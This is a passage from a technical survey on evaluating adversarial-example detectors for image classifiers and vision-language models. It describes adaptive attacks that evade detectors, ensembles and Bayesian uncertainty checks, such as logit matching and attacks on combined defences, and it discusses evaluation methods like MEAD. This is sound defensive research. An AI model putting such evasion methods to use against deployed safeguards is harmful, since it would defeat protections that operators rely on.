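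This method does not suit every detector. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested uses dropout, classifying each image many times with different random parts of the network switched off. It flags the image if the predictions vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it through G, it still detected 60% of the examples, because its uncertainty score and the logits differ too much in scale to optimize together. They then tried to make many randomly reduced versions of the network choose the same wrong class, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. Anyone who had run only the first attack would have badly overestimated the detector's robustness.

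### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against oblivious attacks. Under fully informed attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets.

The table shows results for four of the detectors. The last two columns give the average l2 size of the change the attacker needed, first to fool the classifier alone and then to fool the detector as well.

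| Detector and dataset | Oblivious CW examples caught | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines pixels, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 81%, at an FPR of 28% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
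| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The first two detectors caught at least 98% of the oblivious examples, but an informed attacker beat them every time with changes only 10% to 13% larger. The detector that examines hidden layers was unreliable even against oblivious attacks. It caught 99% of examples from simple ones such as FGSM, but only 81% of CW examples, at an FPR too high for most uses.

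CW has no fixed budget, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean that every attack would stay within a given ε. A detector can force attackers to make larger changes to an image without stopping them. Dropout did this best, increasing the size of the change on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. But Carlini and Wagner considered a change of that size imperceptible, and it is smaller than the 1.74 that results from shifting every pixel value by 8/255.

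Keeping the trained detector secret gave little extra protection. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker and the defender separate halves of the training images and had each train a version of the extra-class detector. Examples made against the attacker's version fooled the defender's 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than those needed when neither model had a detector. Against the dropout detector on MNIST, 90% of examples transferred, and making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%.

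Some of the apparent successes came from quirks of the data. One detector used a statistical method to find the main directions in which images vary. It worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, and attacks usually changed them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

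### Thirteen defences in 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences against informed attackers more often. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But the team examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, though most had already been tested against some form of adaptive attack.

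They found that researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one. One of the thirteen, a detector from the 2019 paper *The Odds are Odd*, shows how such a test can mislead. It adds random noise to an image and checks how much the gap between the logits of the predicted class and another class shrinks. If z is the list of logits, y the predicted class, i another class and δ the noise, the score is

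s = [z(x)_y − z(x)_i] − average over δ of [z(x + δ)_y − z(x + δ)_i].

The following figures are invented to show how the score works:

| Image | Gap without noise | Average gap with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| PGD example | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| CW example | 1 | −8 | 9 |
| Example designed to pass | 10 | 8 | 2 |

In the original paper, the detector's designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255. They had tried an attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise, but it still pushed the classifier's confidence too high.

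Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean image x_t from another class and adjusted x′ to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

The attack makes the logits of the adversarial example resemble those of an ordinary image, so the classifier's confidence is ordinary too. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the attack's objective over random noise, the detector caught none.

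Another version of the detector used ten sources of noise instead of one. It caught only 10% of the logit-matching examples, fewer than the simpler version, because the extra checks required more lenient thresholds to keep the FPR fixed. Adding checks can therefore weaken a detector against an attack that passes most of them.

Another of the thirteen defenses combined three networks, a class score with four parts, and a separate detection step. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one part of the score mattered much. An attack on that part reduced the classifier's accuracy below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detection step caught only 20% of the examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, a second attack, which copied the hidden features of an image from another class, then fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

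Tramèr and colleagues show that a paper can include an adaptive attack and still greatly overestimate how robust its defence is. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than sampling at random, and they do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless.

### Is an ensemble harder to attack?

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested SFAD only against attackers who did not know about it. They assumed that its ensemble design would make an informed attack very hard, and left such attacks to future work. The assumption is natural because the attacker has to get past every check, but we can't tell from it how much harder each additional check makes the attack.

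A simplified calculation helps here. Suppose that getting past any one of k models requires a change with an l2 size of 1 in a direction specific to that model, and that smaller movements in that direction don't work. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between any two of these directions. The smallest change that gets past all k models has size

√( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ).

| Cosine similarity ρ | 2 models | 10 models | 100 models |
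|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| 0 (right angles) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10.00 |

The argument for ensembles holds if the models require incompatible changes. If ten models require changes at right angles to one another, the attacker needs a change more than three times as large as for one model, which may exceed the permitted size. If two models require changes in nearly opposite directions, with a ρ of −0.9, the change must be 4.5 times as large as for one model, and if the directions are exactly opposite, no change works. But if the directions overlap even modestly, one change works against all the models. With ρ at 0.5, going from ten models to a hundred increases the required size by only about 4%.

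The checks in an ensemble can't be wholly incompatible, because a detector has to accept most clean images. A typical photograph of a dog therefore passes every check, and the classifier labels it "dog". The attacker needs an image that also passes every check and is labelled "dog", but lies within the perturbation budget around a photograph of a cat. An ensemble can make such images rarer or put them out of the attacker's reach.

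SFAD looks vulnerable because its support models all take their input from the protected classifier's last three layers. An attacker therefore has one set of activations to imitate, regardless of how many support models there are. Support models that take the pixels as input don't have this weakness, although a single change to the image may still fool them all.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the argument on three combined defences. They started with up to 100 test images per dataset, kept those the classifier labelled correctly, and found a successful adversarial example for every one.

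The first target was Feature Squeezing, which combines two methods that are supposed to cover each other's weaknesses. Reducing the number of colours removes faint changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The table gives the average l2 size of the change needed.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
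| Detector that combines both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The combination required a change 23% larger than its stronger component did on MNIST, but a smaller one on CIFAR-10. This probably reflects how well each search worked, since every figure is the smallest change the attack found and a smaller one may exist. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average detector score than the originals (0.168 against 0.225), so no sensible threshold would have separated them.

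The second defence combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the ten MNIST digits. For any given digit, the general classifier and ten specialists have to agree. He and colleagues made all eleven choose the same wrong digit with an average change of 2.50, 81% larger than an undefended classifier required. The simplified formula would give an increase of about 230% if the eleven models had required changes at right angles. The 81% may overstate the benefit, because the attack on the ensemble had to reach a randomly assigned digit, while the attack on the undefended classifier could apparently aim for any wrong one.

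For the third test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that different researchers had designed independently, and rejected a CIFAR-10 image if any of them flagged it. The detectors were a network that takes pixels as input, a network that takes hidden-layer activations as input, and a density check, which measures how unusual an image's activations are in the classifier's last hidden layer. He and colleagues first attacked each detector alone and recorded how often the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the other two.

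| Attack aimed at | Fooled the pixel network | Fooled the hidden-layer network | Fooled the density check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Hidden-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density check | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He et al. suggest that this transfer explains why the combination failed, but it can be only part of the reason, because an attack on one detector fooled all three at most 51% of the time. When they attacked all three together, they succeeded on every image, and the average change to the image rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Testing an ensemble only with attacks on single detectors can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

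One could reply that three detectors are too few. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes combining many weak defences, each a classifier trained on images altered in a different way. It argues that no set of two or three works against every type of attack, but that a larger and more varied set can stop the attacks that smaller sets miss. This is a good reason to expect better coverage of known attacks. Against an attacker who targets the whole set, however, the benefit depends on whether fooling the added models requires different changes to the image.

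The dropout detector offers some support for large ensembles, since its randomly reduced networks act as a large ensemble. It made the attacker distort images five times as much, the largest increase among the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10. The attack still succeeded, but the increase would matter if the attacker could make only small changes to each image.

### Bayesian neural networks

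Bayesian neural networks extend the idea of using many networks. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over possible weights instead of one value for each weight, so it can produce many slightly different networks and average their predictions. Researchers hoped that disagreement among these networks would reveal adversarial examples.

The usual detector score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which combines two kinds of uncertainty:

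total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks.

If one network is certain of "dog" and another is certain of "cat", their average prediction is 50% for each class. Its entropy is 0.69, all from disagreement between the networks. If both networks give each class 50%, the entropy is still 0.69, but none of it comes from disagreement. Smith and Gal (2018) argued in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the disagreement term, which they call mutual information, was effective for detecting attacks.

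Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined this claim in *Attacking Bayes* and found several errors in the earlier code, including one that weakened the attack by applying the conversion from logits to probabilities twice. After they corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance, and disagreement worked no better than total uncertainty.

They then ran their own tests with four ways of training Bayesian networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most exact but too slow for large networks. Monte Carlo dropout (MCD) and two forms of variational inference (PSVI and FSVI) are faster approximations. The main attack was PGD with 40 steps, aimed only at making the averaged prediction wrong. A stronger version, PGD+, added 40 steps to lower the uncertainty.

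Half of the test images were clean and half adversarial. Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on accepted images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Rejecting images at random would score about 50%. If the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every adversarial one, a perfect detector would score about 85%, and one that rejected every clean image first would score about 15%. (The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5%, which treat the accuracy curve as a straight line.)

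| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, MCD | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, PSVI | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MCD | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PSVI | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD brought every method close to the minimum, although the attack was not designed to lower uncertainty. The networks were more certain about the adversarial images than about the clean ones, so the detectors mostly rejected clean images. After 40 steps of PGD, nearly all the sampled networks probably agree on the wrong class with high confidence. FGSM takes only one step and leaves the networks less certain, so a test on FGSM alone would have made the detectors look effective.

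*The Odds are Odd* could catch ordinary PGD examples because its score rises when confidence is abnormally high, as it is for these examples. These detectors missed them because their uncertainty thresholds flag only low confidence.

HMC on MNIST was an exception, staying above 60% under both PGD attacks. That is better than chance, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 47.7% under PGD and 41.3% under PGD+. It may therefore still detect some attacks on very simple images, but it required too much computation to be included in the CIFAR-10 tests.

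### Training a detector on informed attacks

Designers can also use informed attacks to train the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the protected classifier fixed and train one support model, called a verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns from attacks designed to fool both.

They first build an activation signature for each class, a set of up to 256 activations in the classifier's later layers that best distinguish genuine images of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. For each activation, the signature includes the median on clean images and the typical spread. An image is close to the "dog" signature if its activations differ little from those medians, relative to the spread.

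Training then repeats two steps. An attack first looks for an altered image u, within an l∞ budget of 8/255, that minimises

C(f(u), r) − C(g(u), y) + 0.05 × G(u, r).

Here f is the classifier, g the verifier, y the correct class, r a chosen wrong class and C the classification loss. Minimising the first term makes the classifier predict r, and minimising the second moves the verifier away from the correct class. The penalty G (unrelated to Carlini and Wagner's G) is small if the image's activations fit the signature of class r and are farther from those of other classes. In the second step, the verifier learns to give this image its correct label, while still classifying clean images correctly and imitating the classifier on them.

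The deployed detector no longer needs the signatures. Its score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the class the classifier predicts. If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

The verifier is less accurate than the classifier, which limits how strict these thresholds can be. On a balanced set of clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%, so their labels must differ on at least 7.7% of the images. The detector rejected only 5.6%, so it accepts some images for which the verifier predicts a different class. An attacker therefore does not always have to change the verifier's label.

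Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran detector-aware attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs in ten classes. For each attack, they collected 1,000 examples that made the classifier output an assigned wrong class, then measured how many the detector missed. The table gives averages over three training runs for detector-aware PGD at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | Examples that got past the detector |
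|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |

The last column uses the class-specific thresholds, so it and the TPR at 5% FPR do not add up to exactly 100%. More than half of the successful attacks on the classifier also beat the detector. An attacker who could choose the easiest wrong class, instead of being assigned one, would do at least as well.

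The four rival detectors did much worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each of them directly. Two of them, maximum probability and energy, use only the classifier's output. Maximum probability flags low confidence, and energy combines all the logits. The other two are a simplified Mahalanobis detector and a logistic regression trained on activations.

| Detector | Got past it, CIFAR-10 | Got past it, SVHN | Got past it, STL-10 |
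|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Activation logistic regression | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Maximum probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

This is a large improvement, but none of these rivals had been trained on informed attacks. The comparison also omits an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, so it does not show whether the verifier works better than making the classifier itself more robust.

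The signatures were not responsible for the improvement. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second version that was identical except that its training attacks ignored the signatures. The version without signatures detected informed PGD attacks better on both datasets in the comparison:

| Version | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Got past it, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | Got past it, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signatures | 0.791 | 57.2% | 0.805 | 56.4% |
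| Without signatures | 0.832 | 51.1% | 0.855 | 53.2% |

A likely reason is that imitating a signature uses up some of the training attack's budget, leaving less to challenge the verifier. The test attacker doesn't need to imitate signatures because the deployed detector never checks them. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, mainly on CIFAR-10.

Training on informed attacks mattered far more. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left it out in a separate CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC under PGD fell from 0.817 to 0.010, and 99.8% of the examples got past the verifier. That made it about as easy to evade as the four competing detectors.

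The protection did not extend reliably to other kinds of change. Two other l∞ attacks gave almost the same results as PGD, but they also optimized against the verifier within the same budget, so they are weak evidence that the detector generalizes. Under a detector-aware CW attack with an l2 budget of 3.0, the TPR at 5% FPR fell to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, below the 5% expected from rejecting images at random. On STL-10 the TPR rose to 62.0%, possibly because the same l2 budget allows much less change per pixel in a larger image.

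## Which attacks, budgets and datasets are in the test

A detector's score depends on the attacks in the test, even when the attacker's knowledge stays the same. Granese and colleagues found detailed evidence of this when they tested five detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without retraining them for each attack. The attacks differed in objective, norm and budget, and none took the detector into account.

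The five detectors were Feature Squeezing, MagNet, LID, NSS and KD-BU. NSS checks for departures from natural scene statistics, the regular patterns in the pixel values of ordinary photographs. KD-BU combines how densely training images surround an input in the network's last hidden layer with how uncertain the network's prediction is. The researchers trained the three supervised detectors, NSS, KD-BU and LID, on PGD examples with an l∞ budget of 0.03125, or about 8/255.

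### The attack's objective

PGD changes an image in whatever direction increases a chosen quantity, called its objective. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which grows as the correct class becomes less probable. Granese and colleagues also used Gini impurity, which grows as the classifier spreads its probability more evenly, and two measures of how far the class probabilities have moved from their original values (KL divergence and Fisher-Rao distance). If q_c is the probability of class c and y is the correct class, then

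cross-entropy = −ln q_y

Gini impurity = 1 − √( Σ_c q_c² ).

Suppose two altered versions of a cat photograph both fool a classifier. It gives the first a probability of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat", and the second 0.51 for "dog" and 0.49 for "cat". An attacker maximizing cross-entropy would choose the first, confident mistake, which scores 4.6 against 0.71, while one maximizing Gini impurity would choose the second, uncertain mistake, which scores 0.29 against 0.01.

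Granese and colleagues used these two objectives in their toy experiment with two clouds of points, and also trained a detector on both:

| Detector trained on | Accuracy on cross-entropy attack | Accuracy on Gini attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attack | 71% | 62% |
| Gini attack | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

Training on both attacks gave a compromise detector that did worse on each attack than one trained on that attack alone. The attacks differed in budget as well as objective. The researchers used a budget of 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini impurity so that each attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%.

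The objective also mattered on CIFAR-10. In PGD attacks with a limit on the l1 norm (the total size of all changes to an image), switching from cross-entropy to Gini impurity cut Feature Squeezing's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.735 but raised LID's from 0.696 to 0.889. The ranking of these two detectors therefore depends on which objective a test uses.

At an l2 budget of 2, Feature Squeezing had to reject 3.6% of benign images to catch 95% of the cross-entropy examples, but 68% to catch the same share of the Gini examples.

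### The norm

The next table gives average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks in three norms. PGD used cross-entropy throughout.

| Detector | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0.928 | 0.874 | 0.730 |
| KD-BU | 0.700 | 0.716 | 0.648 |
| LID | 0.696 | 0.737 | 0.757 |
| NSS | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| MagNet | 0.498 | 0.523 | 0.792 |

MagNet is the worst of the five against l1 attacks and the best against l∞ attacks, while Feature Squeezing drops from first to fourth. But the columns differ in more than the norm. The l∞ tests were stricter, because the detector had to catch at least three attacks on each image, and they allowed much larger changes. Even the smallest l∞ budget, 0.03125, allows an l2 change of up to 1.73, nearly as much as the largest l2 budget for PGD, which was 2.

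MagNet's apparent advantage on l∞ attacks is largely due to the budgets rather than the norm. Most of it disappears when changes of similar size are compared. MagNet's AUROC was 0.600 at the smallest l∞ budget and 0.593 for PGD at an l2 budget of 1.5. Its l∞ average is high mainly because the other l∞ budgets went up to 0.5, where its AUROC was 0.990.

### The budget

Larger changes are often easier to detect. The table shows results for PGD with cross-entropy and an l2 budget on CIFAR-10, along with the share of images on which the attack fooled the classifier.

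| Budget | Classifier fooled | NSS | KD-BU | LID | Feature Squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 39% | 0.495 | 0.590 | 0.675 | 0.746 | 0.426 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.683 | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.962 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.844 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.990 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.968 | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.672 |

Four of the five detectors would have an AUROC above 0.96 in a test at a budget of 2. At 0.5, only Feature Squeezing reaches that level, although the attack fools the classifier almost as often as at 2.

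This is probably because PGD keeps changing the image after the label has flipped. The extra steps make the image look less normal to a detector, but the attacker doesn't need them. A budget is a limit, so an attacker allowed changes of size 2 can stop at 0.5. The high scores at large budgets therefore apply to an attack that changes the image more than it needs to, and they don't show that a larger budget makes the detector safer.

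The pattern does not hold for every attack. With Gini impurity as the objective, Feature Squeezing's AUROC was 0.757 at a budget of 0.5 and 0.711 at a budget of 2. Gini impurity is highest when the classifier gives every class equal probability, so moving the image deep into another class does not help the attack. A test should include more than one objective and budgets at which the attack only just succeeds.

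### The dataset

Detectors that work on MNIST often do much worse on CIFAR-10. This table uses PGD with cross-entropy and the same seven l1 budgets on both datasets:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.982 | 0.498 |
| NSS | 0.970 | 0.674 |
| LID | 0.837 | 0.696 |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| KD-BU | 0.599 | 0.700 |

MagNet is nearly perfect on MNIST but no better than guessing on photographs. Its network reconstructs MNIST digits easily because they are a few strokes on a plain background, so a faint change stands out as an error. The network reproduces the texture and detail in photographs less well, and the resulting errors can hide a change of the same size.

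MNIST classifiers are harder to fool than CIFAR-10 classifiers, so attackers have to make larger and more visible changes. At an l2 budget of 0.5, PGD fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 93% of images but the MNIST classifier on only 2%. MNIST results at small budgets therefore cover only the few images whose classification is easiest to change.

Feature Squeezing and KD-BU both did better on the photographs in CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so a reader can't predict a detector's result on photographs by subtracting a fixed amount from its MNIST score. MNIST is useful for quick experiments, but a detector meant for photographs needs to be tested on them.

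### MEAD: catching every attack on an image

Testing each attack separately leaves open how often a detector would miss at least one of them. MEAD, the evaluation method that Granese and colleagues propose, measures this directly:

1. Choose a norm and a budget, and run every attack in that group on each test image.
2. Discard the altered images that do not fool the classifier.
3. Run the detector on the original images and on the remaining altered ones.
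4. Count an attacked image as detected only if the detector rejects all of its remaining versions.

For example, if three of four attacks on an image fool the classifier and the detector catches only two of those three, the image counts as missed. Benign images count in the usual way. Repeating the last two steps at different thresholds gives an AUROC.

The result depends on whether the detector misses different attacks on the same images. Suppose that all four attacks fool the classifier on every image, and that the detector catches each attack on 90% of images. If it misses all four on the same 10% of images, it still catches all four on 90%. If the misses never overlap, they affect 4 × 10% = 40% of images, and the detector catches all four on only 60%. If the misses are independent, the share is

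0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.6%.

The next table compares single objectives with all four together on CIFAR-10. The ranges run from each detector's worst objective to its best.

| Detector | l1, one objective | l1, all four | l∞, one objective | l∞, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.671–0.678 | 0.629 | 0.737–0.772 | 0.719 |
| KD-BU | 0.698–0.743 | 0.509 | 0.537–0.681 | 0.368 |
| LID | 0.691–0.889 | 0.508 | 0.713–0.820 | 0.538 |
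| Feature Squeezing | 0.735–0.929 | 0.754 | 0.582–0.775 | 0.527 |
| MagNet | 0.491–0.501 | 0.496 | 0.792–0.802 | 0.780 |

LID and KD-BU lose the most, which suggests that they miss different objectives on different images. MagNet loses almost nothing, and Granese and colleagues conclude that if it detects the hardest version of an image, it usually detects the others too.

Feature Squeezing's l1 score is higher for all four objectives together than for Gini impurity alone. This can happen because each score discards the images on which no attack succeeded. Suppose the cross-entropy attack fools the classifier on 90 images, and the detector catches all 90. The Gini attack fools it on only 60 of them, and the detector catches 30, so the detection rate for Gini alone is 50%. With both attacks together, the detector still misses 30 images, but out of 90, so the rate is 67%. The other 30 images,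 on which the Gini attack failed, now count as detected because the detector caught the cross-entropy attack on them.

A single attack can also dominate the result. For all the attacks at each budget, NSS had an l∞ AUROC of 0.960 at 0.0625 and 0.973 at 0.25. At 0.125, its AUROC was 0.094, which means it consistently gave the adversarial images less suspicious scores than benign ones. This was the only CIFAR-10 budget at which the researchers included Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Without this budget, NSS's l∞ average would be 0.844 instead of 0.719.

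### Is the worst case fairer than an average?

Adding similar attacks can easily distort an average detection rate. Suppose a detector catches one attack on every image and another on half of them, for an average of 75%. If the tester adds two minor variants of the first attack, and the detector also catches these on every image, the average rises to 87.5% although the detector has not improved. The share of images on which it catches every attack stays at 50%.

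The worst case also fits an attacker who can try several attacks and needs only one to work. In the example with four independent attacks, this attacker gets past the detector on 34.4% of images. The average is a better guide if the attacker can't tell which attack will work and either has a single attempt or is locked out after the first rejected image. That attacker succeeds on 10% of images.

The worst-case test gets harder as the list of attacks grows. Granese and colleagues ran twelve attacks per image at most of the l∞ budgets. A detector that caught each attack independently on 90% of images would catch all twelve on only 28%. MEAD scores for l1 and l∞ are therefore not directly comparable, and neither are scores from two papers with different attack lists.

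The AUROC expected from chance also depends on the number of attacks. A detector that gives every image an independent random score has an AUROC of 0.5 against a single attack but only 0.2 against four together, because the benign image must then get the lowest of five random scores. LID's AUROC of 0.508 against all four l1 attacks is therefore above chance.

MEAD's overall score is still an average, giving equal weight to four groups of attacks: l1, l2, l∞, and a single attack that rotates and shifts the image. On CIFAR-10, NSS scores 0.718 and Feature Squeezing 0.664. Without the rotation attack, Feature Squeezing leads with 0.677 to NSS's 0.663.

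The worst-case rate is the better headline figure for a detector that faces persistent attackers, provided that the list of attacks is public and the rate for each attack appears beside it. It covers only the attacks someone chose to run, and an adaptive attack could do more damage than any of them.

### Attacks the detector has not trained on

A supervised detector's results depend on the attacks used to train it as well as those used to test it. ENAD did worse in every comparison when its designers tuned it only on FGSM. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a comparison method trained on fast gradient and PGD examples caught between 51% and 90% of examples from new attacks, depending on the attack. If half of the test images were clean, as the published figures suggest, its FPR was 8% or 9% for every new attack. When the examples came from a different network, its TPR on CW fell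 from 51% to 17%.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns each classification into a graph, with the strongly active parts of the network as points and the connections between them as lines. A second neural network learns to tell benign graphs from adversarial ones. The paper separates three kinds of test. Its CIFAR-10 tests used three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and part of AutoAttack) and three black-box ones.

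| Test | Training attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack | The attack in the test | 96.75% to 99% |
| Mixed attacks | All six | 99.75% to 100% |
| New black-box attacks | Three white-box attacks | 98.3% |
| New white-box attacks | Three black-box attacks | 96.7% to 100% |

The mixed test includes no new attacks, and Ben Hmida and colleagues rightly avoid calling it evidence of generalization. The last two rows are more relevant, but it is surprising that the detector scored 100% on FGSM without training on it and only 96.75% after training on it. Chance may explain the difference, because the published rates in the last two rows fit a test of just 30 benign and 30 adversarial images. If a detector catches 30 out of 30, the 95% interval for its true TPR runs from 88% to 100%.

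The budget is a bigger concern because the researchers allowed l∞ changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. They did this to see whether the graphs would still differ under strong attacks. If larger changes are easier to detect in the graphs, the scores may be lower at the usual budget.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests new attacks and new datasets separately. Its detector, SAEgis, protects vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compare clean and adversarial images to find the 256 features most associated with attacks. SAEgis counts how many of these are active across a new image and rejects the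 image if the count is too high.

The researchers set the threshold on clean images to give an FPR of about 2%. They tested SAEgis with one layer of the model and with an ensemble of three layers. They compared SAEgis with a "dense" detector, which uses the raw activations, and with PIP, which uses the model's attention to the image when it answers irrelevant questions. The FPRs in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

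| Detector | TPR, same dataset and attack | TPR, new attack | TPR, new dataset | FPR, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 89.9% | 40.7% | 85.3% | 8% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 8% |
| Dense, three layers | 98.6% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 47% |
| PIP | 92.4% | 83.2% | 70.4% | 2% |

On the same two target attacks, switching to an unfamiliar training attack lowered SAEgis's TPR by 46.6 percentage points with one layer but only 1.0 with three. The researchers suggest that the early layers respond to fine textures, which vary less between attacks than the broader features in later layers. The dense detector generalized equally well to new attacks, so the benefit seems to come from using several layers rather than from the sparse autoencoder.

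On new datasets, the dense detector still caught nearly every adversarial image but also rejected almost half of the clean ones. SAEgis did much better, though its three-layer version reached a false positive rate of 22% in one test, which used ordinary photographs after training on medical images. A threshold that gives a 2% false alarm rate on one kind of image can give a much higher rate on another.

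How much these tests reveal depends on how new the attack is to the detector. SAEgis was trained on an older attack and tested on two newer ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which activate almost the same features as each other. The researchers had also used FOA-Attack to choose the layers, so it was not completely new to the design. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes 16 combinations of different training and test attacks, but its four attacks allow only 12 such combinations. The other four are presumably tests on its mixed set, which would include the training attack.

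A more demanding test would add an attack that works in a different way. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) includes a flow-based attack, which moves parts of the image slightly instead of adding noise. Changing the dataset too would make the test harder still. The SAEgis tests changed either the attack or the dataset but never both, whereas a deployed detector may well face unfamiliar attacks on unfamiliar images.

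## How outcomes are counted

Two researchers can run the same attack on the same detector, record the same result for every image, and still publish very different figures, because they may leave out different images, count different outcomes as successes, or set different thresholds.

### Several rates from the same 100 images

Suppose a tester makes one altered version of each of 100 images. The tester records whether the protected classifier labels the altered version correctly and whether the detector rejects it. These invented results will serve for every measure below:

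| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier is wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Classifier is right | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The tester also runs the 100 original images. The classifier mislabels six of them, both before and after the attack, and the detector wrongly rejects four others. The detector rejects the altered versions of eight of these ten images and accepts those of the other two, which are both among the six that the classifier mislabels.

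The next table gives five measures for this detector. For comparison, it adds a system with no detector and one that rejects every image.

| Measure | Calculation | This detector | No detector | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, all attacked inputs | 55/100 | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| TPR, successful attacks only | 45/60 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Detected or correctly classified | (55 + 30)/100 | 85% | 40% | 100% |
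| The same, for images classified correctly before the attack | (94 − 13)/94 | 86% | 43% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy with detection | (85 − 8)/100 | 77% | 40% | 0% |

The two TPRs differ because this detector catches 75% of the attacks that fool the classifier but only 25% of those that fail. Counting only successful attacks makes sense if the aim is to prevent wrong answers, since missing a failed attack does no harm. Counting every attempt makes more sense if the aim is to notice that someone is attacking the system.

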